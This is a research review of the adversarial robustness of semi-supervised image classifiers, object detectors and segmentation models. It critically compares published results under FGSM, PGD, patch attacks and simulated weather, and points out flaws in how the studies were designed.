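| Surrogate | WideResNet-28-8 | Faster R-CNN | DeepLabv3+ |
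| Stated budget ε | 8/255 | none | none |

Pseudo-Label, from 2013, is the simplest of the classification methods and uses pseudo-labelling without consistency training. The other four classification methods combine pseudo-labelling with consistency training, as does PseCo in detection. Among the segmentation methods, CutMix pastes parts of one image into another, CutOut blanks out parts of an image, and ReCo trains the network to give pixels of the same class similar features.

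The label ratios are not comparable across the tasks. The usual training sets of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 have 50,000 images and that of SVHN about 73,000, so the classifiers had labels for 20%, 8% and 1.4% of their images. (The paper describes the other 50,000 CIFAR-100 images as test images. That would leave no separate unlabelled set, so it is probably a slip.)

For comparison, Jo and colleagues also ran a white-box attack on each target, but only single-step FGSM.

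### The results

The 68% to 98% range for classification covers Pseudo-Label on three datasets. The smallest loss was on SVHN, where FGSM reduced accuracy from 90.3% to 28.5%. The largest was on CIFAR-10, where 100-step PGD reduced it from 86.2% to 1.8%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

On CIFAR-100, where Jo and colleagues tested all five methods, the newer ones lost much less accuracy. PGD with 100 steps reduced Pseudo-Label's accuracy from 63.5% to 2.6%, but FixMatch's only from 77.3% to 44.4% and SimMatch's from 79.2% to 51.6%. The table gives the range of relative drops across methods and label ratios, computed from the published scores.

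| Targets | FGSM via surrogate | PGD-10 via surrogate | PGD-100 via surrogate | White-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label on CIFAR-100 | 80% | 95% | 96% | 86% |
| Four newer classifiers on CIFAR-100 | 37–42% | 32–40% | 35–45% | 50–74% |
| Three detectors on COCO | 31–52% | 56–82% | 92–97% | 63–73% |
| Three segmentation models on Pascal VOC | 39–48% | 51–64% | 50–65% | 43–53% |

Without Pseudo-Label, how the tasks rank in vulnerability depends on the attack. Under FGSM examples made on a surrogate model, the ranges of performance loss for the three tasks overlap. Under white-box FGSM, segmentation models did best overall, and classifiers and detectors lost similar shares of their performance. Under PGD with 100 steps, detectors lost the most and classifiers the least. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) also found that classification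 lost the least when all three tasks used the same backbone.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* at least used the same backbone across tasks, whereas Jo and colleagues changed the dataset, architecture and surrogate along with the task.

The detection figures in their text also disagree with their table. The text gives a range of 50% to 91%, but the range calculated from the table's scores is 31% to 97%. Some of the scores for Unbiased Teacher are also doubtful. The table lists mAPs of 13.83 and 13.27 under FGSM and 13.27 and 4.82 under MI-FGSM. The same three numbers appear in a table of CIFAR-100 accuracies, so someone probably copied them by mistake. Without Unbiased Teacher, the FGSM range for detectors narrows to 37–51%, and the ranges for PGD-100 and white-box FGSM barely change.

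A replication could settle which numbers are right, but nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026. A companion paper, *Empirical Investigation of Adversarial Attacks for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2024), is not an independent check because the same three researchers wrote it.

### Why the results do not rank the tasks

The most serious problem is that Jo and colleagues state PGD's budget (ε = 8/255) and step size (2/255) for classification but not for detection or segmentation. If the detectors faced a larger budget than the classifiers, their larger losses would be weak evidence that detection is more vulnerable.

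Going from 10 to 100 steps of PGD changed the relative drop by at most five percentage points in classification and segmentation, but increased it by 12 to 41 points in detection. Soft Teacher with 1% of labels, for example, kept 8.42 mAP after 10 steps and 0.88 after 100. A small change is expected at the stated settings, because four steps are enough to move a pixel value to the edge of the budget. The detection loss may be harder to maximise, but the larger change could also occur if the detection attack used a larger budget or a smaller step size than stated, so that 10 steps could not reach the edge. The detection budget therefore seems worth checking.

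Even with an identical ε, the attacks would not have been equal, because the images differ in size. A 32 by 32 pixel CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, while a typical 640 by 480 pixel COCO photograph has about 920,000. Goodfellow and colleagues' point about the number of inputs suggests that larger images could make detectors and segmentation models more vulnerable than classifiers, regardless of the task.

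The surrogates also differed in quality, and a poor surrogate makes the target look robust. The detection surrogate learned from as little as 1% of COCO, and Liu and colleagues had measured only 9.05 mAP for a detector trained on that share of labels alone. The CIFAR-100 surrogate had 10,000 labelled images, which were much simpler than COCO's.

Comparing FGSM from the surrogate with white-box FGSM gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because the attack is the same and only the source of the gradient differs. Dividing the loss of score in the first case by the loss in the second gives these shares:

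- For the segmentation models, the surrogate delivered 88% to 92% of the white-box damage.
- For the four newer classifiers, it delivered 55% to 73%.
- For Soft Teacher and PseCo, it delivered 51% to 76%.

These shares are based on the score, while the R of Demontis and colleagues is based on the loss, but both indicate how well a surrogate stands in for its target. The segmentation surrogates were close stand-ins, so poor transfer cannot explain the segmentation models' smaller drops in score under white-box FGSM. The drops may still reflect the choice of attack. FGSM and PGD were designed for classifiers, and researchers have since built attacks specifically for segmentation, including *SegTrans* (2025) and *TsallisPGD* (2026).

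The differences between accuracy, mAP and mIoU also make the results harder to compare across tasks. Jo and colleagues report only the overall scores, so readers cannot tell how many objects the attack caused the detectors to miss.

### How strong the attack is

Jo and colleagues' attack does less damage to the newer classifiers than a white-box attack, although they conclude that the two do about the same. White-box FGSM left FixMatch with 23.3% accuracy, while the strongest attack from the surrogate left it with 44.4%.

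For Pseudo-Label, the detectors and the segmentation models, PGD with 100 steps on the surrogate did more damage than white-box FGSM, which takes only one step. An attacker with the target's weights could run the same 100 steps on the target and would normally do far more damage than with FGSM. The white-box scores are therefore a weak benchmark and understate how vulnerable the targets are.

The attack also weakened when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's. In a separate classification test, Jo and colleagues paired WideResNet-28-8, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer as surrogates and targets. Accuracy fell by 6% to 35%, depending on the pair and the attack. This supports their conclusion that an attacker can succeed without knowing the model, but the drops are far smaller than the 68% to 98% they report for Pseudo-Label with a matching architecture. Much of the success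 in the main experiments may therefore come from using similar networks rather than from sharing data. The comparison is loose because they do not name the semi-supervised method used to train the targets in this test.

Another experiment varied the surrogate's width but kept its depth the same as that of the target, a Pseudo-Label model based on WideResNet-28-8. The surrogates were two, four, six or eight times as wide as a basic residual network. After 10-step PGD, the target's accuracy was 8.35% with the narrowest surrogate and 3.41% with the widest. Jo and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to the wider surrogate's greater capacity. That seems to contradict the finding of Demontis and colleagues that attacks from simpler surrogates transfer better, but Demontis and colleagues changed complexity mainly through regularisation. The widest surrogate also had the same architecture as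 the target, so the experiment can't separate the effect of capacity from that of architectural similarity.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends testing a model against more than two surrogates, including at least one whose internal features closely resemble the target's and at least one whose features do not. Jo and colleagues used only one surrogate architecture for detection and one for segmentation.

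Jo and colleagues trained their surrogates only on labelled images, and an attacker might also do better by using unlabelled ones. *SemiAdv* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used semi-supervised learning in a black-box attack to reduce the number of queries to the target. When only 1% of images are labelled, a semi-supervised surrogate would probably be more accurate and might align better with a semi-supervised target, in which case Jo and colleagues' results understate the threat.

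### The role of semi-supervised training

Jo and colleagues attacked only semi-supervised models, with no supervised control. Their results show that such models can be attacked through public data, but not that they are easier to attack than other models. To test whether semi-supervised training makes a model more vulnerable, one would attack the same architecture trained in three ways: on the labelled images alone, on those images plus unlabelled ones, and on the whole dataset with all its labels.

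They argue that the scenario is more realistic for semi-supervised learning because the attacker needs access to only the small labelled part of the training data. But the same attacker would have access to all the training data of a supervised model trained entirely on COCO.

Pseudo-Label lost 86% of its accuracy under white-box FGSM, while the newer semi-supervised classifiers lost 50% to 74%, so transfer alone does not explain the gap. Transfer does contribute, since attacks made on the surrogate did 92% as much damage to Pseudo-Label as the white-box attack, a higher share than for any newer method. This may be because Pseudo-Label's training is the most similar to the surrogate's, while the newer methods train on heavily altered images that the surrogate may never have seen. The newer methods' higher clean accuracy may also help them, but the experiment does not isolate either cause.

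The label ratio also affected the detection results. When it rose from 1% to 5%, Soft Teacher's clean mAP increased from 22.4 to 30.7, but its mAP under 10-step PGD fell from 8.42 to 5.40. Its relative drop under white-box FGSM hardly changed, from 72% to 73%, so the detector itself had probably not become much more fragile. Instead, the surrogate, which also had five times as many labels, had become a better stand-in for the detector. PseCo followed the same pattern, though its relative drop under white-box FGSM rose slightly more. In segmentation, where transfer was already high at 1%, the extra labels made little difference.

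When a detector is trained partly on public data, a larger public labelled set helps the attacker as well as the developer. If a study varies the label ratio and gives the attacker the same labels, it changes both the detector and the attack, and only the white-box scores can separate the two effects.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Jo and colleagues also tested adversarial training on CIFAR-100, using the Pseudo-Label method with 10,000 labelled images. They generated attacked copies of the labelled images, the unlabelled images or both, and trained the model on them. Attacking only the unlabelled images gave the most robust model.

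The target model was more robust when a better auxiliary model supplied the pseudo-labels. Robustness also declined as training went on, so Jo and colleagues recommend early stopping, which keeps the version of the model with the lowest loss on a separate validation set. They describe these techniques as useful in all three tasks, but they tested them only on classification, and only with the method that had proved most vulnerable to their attack.

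A defence against transferred attacks also needs testing with a robust surrogate. *RobustBlack* (2024) measured gradient alignment between pairs of models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the robust surrogates had very different architectures and sizes. An adversarially trained model may therefore resist attacks from an ordinary surrogate partly because their gradients align less well. An attacker who suspects the defence can adversarially train the surrogate too, using the same public images.

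## Experiments on semi-supervised models in a single task

Jo, Kim and Suh attacked semi-supervised models in all three tasks, but included no supervised models for comparison and no white-box attack stronger than FGSM. Studies of single tasks fill some of these gaps. For classification, researchers have run strong white-box attacks and varied the number of labels. For detection, one group has compared detectors trained with and without unlabelled images, but its attacks were probably weak. For segmentation, the closest study uses simulated fog and rain instead of adversarial attacks.

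### Classifiers trained with 250 to 4,000 labels

In *Adversarial Attacks on Semi-Supervised Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Tu and colleagues trained four kinds of semi-supervised classifier on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with white-box FGSM. The four were FixMatch, the older Mean Teacher, SNTG and MixMatch. Mean Teacher trains a student to agree with a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. SNTG also pulls the predictions for similar images together and pushes those for dissimilar images apart. MixMatch blends pairs of images, along with their labels or pseudo-labels.

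The table shows FixMatch's accuracy in percent. The relative drops are computed from the published scores.

| Labels | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | Relative drop at ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 91.93 | 90.89 | 86.28 | 73.85 | 20% |
| 500 | 92.40 | 91.45 | 79.41 | 55.88 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 93.23 | 92.14 | 67.69 | 33.78 | 64% |
| 4,000 | 94.75 | 93.21 | 60.19 | 30.99 | 67% |

At ε = 0.1, the number of labels made almost no difference. At ε = 1.0, the model with 250 labels kept more than twice the accuracy of the model with 4,000, although its clean accuracy was slightly lower. The other three methods showed the same pattern, with relative accuracy drops of 18% to 23% at 250 labels and 68% to 71% at 4,000.

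The perturbation budget (ε) that halves clean accuracy follows the same trend. It is about 0.72 for FixMatch with 4,000 labels and 0.81 with 1,000, estimated by linear interpolation. With 500 or 250 labels, even ε = 1.0 did not halve the accuracy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised models become less robust to strong attacks as labels are added. They suggest, but did not test, that training with fewer labels may produce more gradual boundaries between classes, so that a small change to an image affects the prediction less.

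### The missing pixel scale

The results of Ye and colleagues seem at first to contradict these findings. They attacked an ordinary FixMatch model as a baseline for their adversarially trained ones. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, its clean accuracy was 95.08%, almost the same as in the table above. Ten steps of white-box PGD at ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.01%, and AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four strong attacks, reduced it to 0%.

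FixMatch did no better on the other two datasets:

| Dataset | Labels | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 95.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 97.40 | 6.70 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 59.72 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The CIFAR-100 result also shows how much an attacker gains from having the model's weights. In Jo, Kim and Suh's experiment, FixMatch kept 44.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 100 steps of PGD at the same budget, because the attack was computed on a surrogate model. The two models were trained with different numbers of labels, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

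Comparing the budgets of the two classification studies is harder, because Wang and colleagues do not state the scale of their pixel values. If the values ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 1.0 would be 32 times the budget of Ye and colleagues. FGSM could then push every colour value to 0 or 1. For example, a value of 0.40 would become −0.60 or 1.40, and then be clipped to 0 or 1. Little of the photograph would survive, which makes the 74% accuracy of FixMatch with 250 labels on the attacked images very hard to believe.

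If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, ε = 1.0 would equal 1/255 on a 0-to-1 scale, an eighth of the budget that Ye and colleagues used. The two studies' results would then be consistent, with a one-step attack at 1/255 leaving FixMatch with 31% accuracy and a ten-step attack at 8/255 leaving it with almost none.

Two other results are consistent with ε being measured on a scale from 0 to 255. At ε = 0.01, FixMatch lost at most 0.03 percentage points of accuracy. Such a small loss would be expected on that scale, where the change is a hundredth of one intensity level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. In a separate test with 500 labels and ε = 0.3, up to 100 steps of PGD reduced FixMatch's accuracy only from 92.40% to 84.93%. On a scale from 0 to 1, that budget would be more than nine times 8/255, and an undefended model's accuracy should have fallen to zero.

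However, Wang and colleagues also used FGSM with the same stated ε of 0.3 to attack a supervised classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and its accuracy under attack was 57.28%. A change of 0.3/255 would hardly affect a normal MNIST classifier, while 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale is a common perturbation limit for that dataset. Perhaps the software loaded the two datasets on different scales. A faulty attack on CIFAR-10 could also explain the high scores there, so the ε for CIFAR-10 was probably, but not certainly, on the 0-to-255 scale.

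### Does having fewer labels make a classifier more robust?

The unknown scale does not undermine the comparison between 250 and 4,000 labels, provided Wang and colleagues used the same scale for all their CIFAR-10 models, but the comparison has other weaknesses.

The experiments varied the number of labels only under FGSM, which can fail on very confident models. When the probability of the true class rounds to 1 in floating-point arithmetic, the computed gradient of the cross-entropy can be exactly zero, and FGSM then leaves the image unchanged. A model could therefore seem robust because the attack did nothing. AutoAttack guards against this by including Square Attack, which searches for a perturbation without using gradients.

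Against FixMatch with 500 labels at ε = 0.3, FGSM left 86.75% accuracy and the strongest attack, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that uses a different loss, left 82.92%. FGSM therefore does not seem to have greatly overstated this model's robustness. The paper's new attack, a momentum method that looks one step ahead, lowered accuracy the most for the other four methods tested. Wang and colleagues ran these stronger attacks only on models with 500 labels and only at ε = 0.3, so their results cannot show whether the trend across label counts holds under a stronger attack.

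The trend is also oddly uneven. At ε = 1.0, all four methods lost 21 to 30 points of attacked accuracy from 500 to 1,000 labels, but only 2 to 4 points from 1,000 to 4,000. This could be a real threshold, or the models with 250 and 500 labels could have differed from the others in some detail of training. The choice of labelled images could also matter, since 250 labels provide only 25 images per class, and the paper reports no repeated runs on CIFAR-10.

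Wang and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work in which supervised models became more robust as labelled data increased. They did not train supervised CIFAR-10 models themselves, so the contrast is between different papers. The two findings may not conflict, because cutting a supervised model's labels from 4,000 to 250 also cuts the number of images it learns from, while a semi-supervised model still trains on the other images without their labels.

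The results of Ye and colleagues cannot show whether the effect is real, because they used one label count per dataset and their attacks reduced every FixMatch score to almost zero. A useful test would be to train several models at each label count and run AutoAttack at budgets below 1/255, where the scores can still differ. Even a real effect would offer little protection in practice, because a model that loses a fifth of its accuracy to a single-step attack at 1/255 is unlikely to withstand a full attack at 8/255.

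### Patches and image noise against a driving detector

Chen, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust object detection for autonomous driving based on semi-supervised learning*, tested whether unlabelled street scenes make a detector harder to fool. Their method, a form of co-training, uses two detectors to label images for each other:

1. They take two Faster R-CNN detectors with ResNet-50 backbones. The backbones come from two versions of MoCo, a method of self-supervised pretraining. They fine-tune both detectors on KITTI, a driving dataset with 7,481 labelled training images.
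2. Both detectors predict boxes on about 18,400 images from nuScenes, another driving dataset, without using its labels.
3. A box becomes a pseudo-label only if both detectors give it a score above a threshold, agree on the class and place its top-left corner in nearly the same position. The method keeps the higher-scoring version.
4. They retrain the first detector on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images. In the final version they also use BBAug, a set of random colour changes, shifts and rotations that an earlier search found useful for detection.

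Chen and colleagues used patch attacks. Unlike FGSM and PGD on a whole image, these change only the pixels inside a small square, but can change them by any amount. They placed a 100×100-pixel patch in the top-left corner, where it would not cover objects. They optimised one patch, DPatch, to make the detector detect a car there, and another, the contextual patch, to make it miss a chosen class elsewhere in the image.

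The paper also tests snow, fog, frost and three kinds of camera noise, each at the lowest of five strengths. It calls these black-box attacks, but they are random corruptions that aren't designed to fool a particular detector.

The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The last column averages the six corruptions.

| Detector | Clean | DPatch | Contextual patch | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
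| Faster R-CNN, supervised pretraining | 83.20 | 77.36 | 81.96 | 52.75 |
| Faster R-CNN, MoCo v1 pretraining | 84.40 | 84.32 | 84.21 | 55.40 |
| The same with unlabelled images and BBAug | 83.49 | 83.46 | 83.38 | 62.31 |
| FCOS, supervised | 85.39 | 69.86 | 69.20 | 64.76 |
| SSD, supervised | 56.83 | 41.00 | 46.48 | 41.22 |

The semi-supervised detector lost at most 0.11 mAP to the patches. But the MoCo detector lost at most 0.19 mAP even before training on any nuScenes images, so there was almost no room for the unlabelled images to improve robustness. The difference between the first two rows suggests that the robustness came from self-supervised pretraining instead.

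It is also possible that the patches simply failed against these detectors. On the Faster R-CNN with supervised pretraining, DPatch cut the average precision for cars from 90.27 to 73.66 and hardly affected cyclists or pedestrians, which is the pattern that false detections of cars in the corner would produce. On the MoCo detector, average precision for cars only fell from 90.03 to 90.01. The mildest level of random noise and weather lowered the semi-supervised detector's mAP by 21 points. Because the patch did so much less harm than random noise, its small effect is weak evidence of robustness. A patch in another position, or PGD on the whole image, might do much more damage.

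Unlabelled images accounted for only a small part of the improvement under corruptions. With a score threshold of 0.9 and no BBAug, co-training raised clean mAP by 4.38 points but corrupted mAP by only 1.97, and the relative drop rose from 34% to 35%. With the threshold of 0.5 used in the table, BBAug accounted for 5.44 of the 6.91 points gained over the MoCo detector. Chen and colleagues report no detector trained with BBAug on KITTI alone, so that gain may not have depended on the unlabelled images.

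Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that more unlabelled data benefits robustness. They are more cautious in the discussion, where they accept that co-training alone does not reduce the damage from corruptions. In another experiment without BBAug, a detector retrained with 1,624 pseudo-labelled images withstood corruptions better than one retrained with 8,120. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong pseudo-labels and differences between the two datasets may be responsible.

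Only Jo, Kim and Suh appear to have tested semi-supervised detectors with gradient attacks on whole images, in their three-task study and a separate paper on detection.

### Segmentation in fog and rain

Landgraf and colleagues compared UniMatch V2 with a supervised model with the same labels and DINOv2 backbone. They trained both on ordinary Cityscapes images and tested them, without further training, on versions of Cityscapes with simulated fog and rain. The simulation adds fog or rain by a fixed formula, so the experiment tests robustness to weather rather than to adversarial attacks.

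Besides mIoU, they measured whether the models' confidence could be trusted. The expected calibration error sorts pixels into M bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|, summed over the M bins

Here |Bₘ| is the number of pixels in bin m and N is the total number of pixels. If a model's average confidence in a bin is 90% but it classifies only 80% of the bin's pixels correctly, the gap for that bin is 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

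The other measure is the share of misclassified pixels that the model marks as uncertain. A pixel counts as uncertain if its entropy, which is high when the predicted probability is spread over several classes, exceeds the median for the image. About half of all pixels are therefore uncertain, so a model whose uncertainty was unrelated to its errors would score around 50%.

The table shows the models with the larger backbone, ViT-B, and an eighth of the Cityscapes labels, under the heaviest fog and rain.

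| | Clean | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU, supervised | 82.9 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| mIoU, UniMatch V2 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 70.1 |
| Calibration error, supervised | 0.018 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Calibration error, UniMatch V2 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Wrong pixels marked uncertain, supervised | 83.5% | 83.4% | 86.7% |
| Wrong pixels marked uncertain, UniMatch V2 | 58.6% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

UniMatch V2 lost 10% of its mIoU in fog and 17% in rain, compared with 14% and 21% for the supervised model. It lost fewer points of mIoU than the supervised model in 19 of 20 comparisons, which covered two backbone sizes, five label ratios and both kinds of weather. Its training may explain some of this advantage, because it includes strong colour changes, which are a little like the effects of bad weather.

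UniMatch V2's higher clean score does not explain its advantage with ViT-B. The supervised model with half of the labels had a clean mIoU of 84.6, slightly above that of UniMatch V2 with an eighth of them, but its mIoU fell to 72.8 in fog and 65.2 in rain. With the smaller ViT-S backbone, UniMatch V2 did better in the same comparison in fog but not in rain.

UniMatch V2 was much worse than the supervised model at marking its errors as uncertain. A system that sends uncertain predictions to a human for review would miss many more of its mistakes. In one Cityscapes image that Landgraf and colleagues discuss, UniMatch V2 predicted several people with high confidence in an area where the supervised model was uncertain. That area has no true labels. If the evaluation counted such pixels as errors, the percentages may exaggerate the difference between the models. On clean Pascal VOC images with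 92 labels, the two models were almost equal, at 95% for UniMatch V2 and 96% for the supervised model.

The number of labels had no consistent effect on robustness to weather. With ViT-B, UniMatch V2 lost 15% of its mIoU in fog at the lowest label ratio, 1/30, compared with 10% to 11% at higher ratios. With ViT-S, it lost 13% to 14% at every ratio. In classification, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that models trained with few labels were much more robust, although they tested FGSM, which is very different from fog.

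Good performance in fog is weak evidence of resistance to attack, since FixMatch is also trained on heavily distorted images and still failed under PGD.

### The missing attack on segmentation models

As of December 2026, Jo, Kim and Suh's study appears to be the only published direct test-time attack on a semi-supervised segmentation model. *SegMatch* (2023), which develops a semi-supervised method for outlining surgical instruments, noted that nobody had yet applied adversarial attacks to semi-supervised segmentation. Its aim was to improve training with adversarial images. Landgraf and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier studies of segmentation robustness had left out semi-supervised learning.

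Medical imaging is a natural area for testing attacks on semi-supervised models, because expert labels are scarce and researchers have often attacked medical models. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) ran its own segmentation benchmark on skin and lung images, but used the standard networks U-Net and SegNet without semi-supervised training.

Semi-supervised segmentation already works well enough on medical images to make adversarial testing worthwhile. In *Evaluation of Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Huber and colleagues (2025) trained models to outline parts of the heart in MRI scans using labels from a single patient. The mean Dice score, a measure of overlap similar to IoU, was 50.1 for the supervised model and 86.7 for the semi-supervised UniMatch. They reported scores only on clean images.

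### How much evidence each task has

| Study | Task | Test | Control without unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Classification | White-box FGSM at four budgets, stronger attacks at one | None on CIFAR-10 |
| Ye and colleagues | Classification | White-box PGD, AutoAttack | None without adversarial training |
| Chen and colleagues | Detection | Two patches, six random corruptions | Same MoCo detector, trained on KITTI alone |
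| Landgraf and colleagues | Segmentation | Simulated fog and rain | Same backbone and labels |

The two classification studies give the clearest evidence that an attacker can defeat a semi-supervised model. However, they cannot show whether semi-supervised training contributed to the failure, because an ordinary supervised classifier would also be expected to fail under PGD at 8/255. The detection and segmentation studies have better controls but weaker tests. Comparing the damage to FixMatch under PGD with the damage to UniMatch V2 in fog would therefore not show which task is more vulnerable.

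None of the four studies separates the effect of semi-supervised training from that of scarce labels under a strong attack. Chen and colleagues come close for object detection by adding unlabelled images to a fixed labelled set, but their patches barely affected either detector. Landgraf and colleagues vary both the number of labels and the use of unlabelled images, which is the right design for the question, but they test robustness to weather. Running PGD on their pairs of models, with budgets small enough to keep mIoU above zero, would extend the comparison to attacks.

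## Experiments that reuse one pretrained network for all three tasks

Jo, Kim and Suh changed more than the task between their experiments, so we cannot isolate the task's effect from their results. A cleaner design freezes the weights of one pretrained backbone and trains a separate head for each task, so all the models compute the same features from a given image. If an attack harms one model more than another, the difference could come from the head, the loss, the images, the attack or the score, but not from the backbone's weights.

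These experiments matter for semi-supervised learning because many semi-supervised models now start from a public self-supervised backbone. In UniMatch V2, Yang and colleagues switched to DINOv2 and urged other researchers in semi-supervised segmentation to abandon older ResNet backbones. An attacker can download the same DINOv2 weights and study them before seeing the finished model.

These experiments give only indirect evidence about semi-supervised models, because their heads learned from human labels alone, without pseudo-labels or consistency training. Semi-supervised training can also change the backbone (Yang and colleagues tested it both frozen and fine-tuned), and fine-tuning can change how a model responds to an attack.

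### Eight ResNet-50 backbones

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* describes the broadest experiment of this kind, and apparently the only one that includes object detection. It compares eight ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Seven were trained without labels, each by a different method (Barlow Twins, BYOL, DINO, MoCo v3, SimCLR, SwAV and VICReg), and the eighth was trained with labels. The head was a linear layer for classification, DeepLabV3+ for segmentation and Faster R-CNN for detection.

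Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy give the score under every attack in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. The table shows the range across the eight frozen backbones after each backbone's scores are averaged over the attacks.

| Test | Clean score | Score under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ImageNet (accuracy) | 69–76 | 32–41 | 46–57% |
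| Segmentation, Pascal VOC (mIoU) | 74–78 | 17–20 | 73–78% |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes (mIoU) | 59–66 | 10–17 | 74–84% |
| Detection, INRIA Person (mAP) | 86–88 | 13–22 | 75–85% |
| Detection, COCO (mAP) | 32–40 | 12–19 | 50–67% |

Classification is the most robust task by these averages, although its range overlaps with the range for detection on COCO. The choice of detection dataset affected robustness about as much as the choice between detection and classification.

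On ImageNet, self-supervised backbones usually lost less accuracy under attack than the supervised backbone, which lost 55% of its accuracy. MoCo v3 lost 46%, but SwAV lost 57%.

Çağatan and his co-authors also trained linear heads on smaller classification datasets. The backbones that lost the most accuracy on ImageNet tended to lose the most there too, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the relative drops. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the correlation was still 0.88 for universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, but fell to 0.12 for attacks computed separately for each image, such as PGD. A public backbone's robustness to PGD may therefore be a poor predictor of the robustness of a semi-supervised model whose training has updated all its weights.

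The researchers found no strong correlation between robustness on ImageNet and in segmentation, and concluded that robustness in classification does not necessarily carry over to detection either.

### The attacks behind the averages

The ImageNet average covers 34 attacks of very unequal strength. MoCo v3's accuracy was 74.6% on clean images, 72.6% under OnePixel, which alters a single pixel, and 0% under EADEN, which finds its perturbation by solving an optimisation problem. Its average of 40.5% depends heavily on how many weak attacks are included, and adding a few more like OnePixel would make every classifier look more robust.

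The budget matters just as much. Çağatan and colleagues ran 20-step PGD on ImageNet with ε = 0.25 and ε = 1, without stating the scale. The scale is probably 0 to 255, as in the CIFAR-10 tests of Wang and colleagues, because several of these undefended classifiers kept about 42% accuracy at ε = 0.25. The backbones lost 40% to 66% of their accuracy at the smaller budget and 98% or more at the larger one. Raising this small budget fourfold moved classification from the most robust task in the table to the least robust.

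The segmentation average covers seven attacks, and one of them, ASMA, hardly worked. It left 70 to 77 mIoU on Pascal VOC and accounts for more than half of each backbone's average score under attack. Alma, developed by Rony and colleagues, searches for the smallest perturbation that flips 99% of the pixels, and on Pascal VOC it flipped 98% to 99% for every backbone. Alma would need a larger perturbation against a more robust backbone, but the final mIoU would still be close to zero. Çağatan and colleagues report the mIoU and the share of wrong pixels, neither of which measures the size of the perturbation.

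The detection experiments used *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a visible patch attack. It optimises one square pattern on a set of training photographs, then pastes it onto the centre of every person the detector finds. A patch has no ε to compare with the other tasks. In the detection tables, "PGD" and "BIM" refer to the rule for updating the patch, not to a faint change across the whole photograph.

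A patch also hides part of the person. Huang and colleagues measured this effect with a plain grey square, which lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 100 to 61.75. The clean score is 100 by definition because they use the detector's own boxes on the clean images as ground truth. Çağatan and colleagues report no control with a plain patch, so some of the 75% to 85% loss on INRIA Person may come from the patch hiding people.

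Their PGD patch was surprisingly weak. With it, mAP on INRIA Person was still 75 to 83, compared with less than 12 for most of the other patches. Huang and colleagues had found PGD about as effective as the other update rules. Against YOLO v5, a PGD patch reduced mAP to 1.60 and a patch made with the Adam optimiser reduced it to 1.37. The PGD settings in the later experiment may have been unsuitable. Without the PGD patch, the relative drops on INRIA Person would be 86% to 97%.

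### Does the head override the backbone?

All eight backbones lost similar shares of their scores in segmentation. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* interprets this as a sign that attacks mainly target the segmentation modules, and suggests that task-specific components may override the backbone's robustness.

The similarity could also come from the attacks. If an attack continues until 99% of the pixels are misclassified, all backbones will end up with nearly the same score. The backbones did differ under single-step FGSM, which left them with between 28 and 36 mIoU on Pascal VOC. Their relative drops ranged from 52% to 63%, about as wide a spread as on ImageNet.

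The missing correlation is also weak evidence, because there are only eight backbones. Correlating their average relative drops on ImageNet with those in the other tests gives these values, computed from the published scores:

| Compared with ImageNet | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 0.6 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | −0.5 |
| Detection, INRIA Person | −0.2 |
| Detection, COCO | 0.5 |

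With eight points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so these values are compatible with a moderate link or none. The much higher figure for linear classifiers may be partly due to the method, since the same 34 attacks produced both sets of scores.

Çağatan and colleagues did try to separate the head's contribution from the backbone's, but only in classification. They ran FGSM and compared how far it turned the features f with how far it turned the class scores l that the head computes from them:

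D = mean(1 − cos(l, l′)) / mean(1 − cos(f, f′))

Here l′ and f′ are the values for the attacked image. If D is above 1, the scores change direction more than the features do, so the head amplifies the attack. On CIFAR-10 with linear heads, SwAV had a D of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a D of 1.5 and lost 58%. The supervised backbone had a higher D than SimCLR, at 1.8, but lost less of its accuracy, at 53%.

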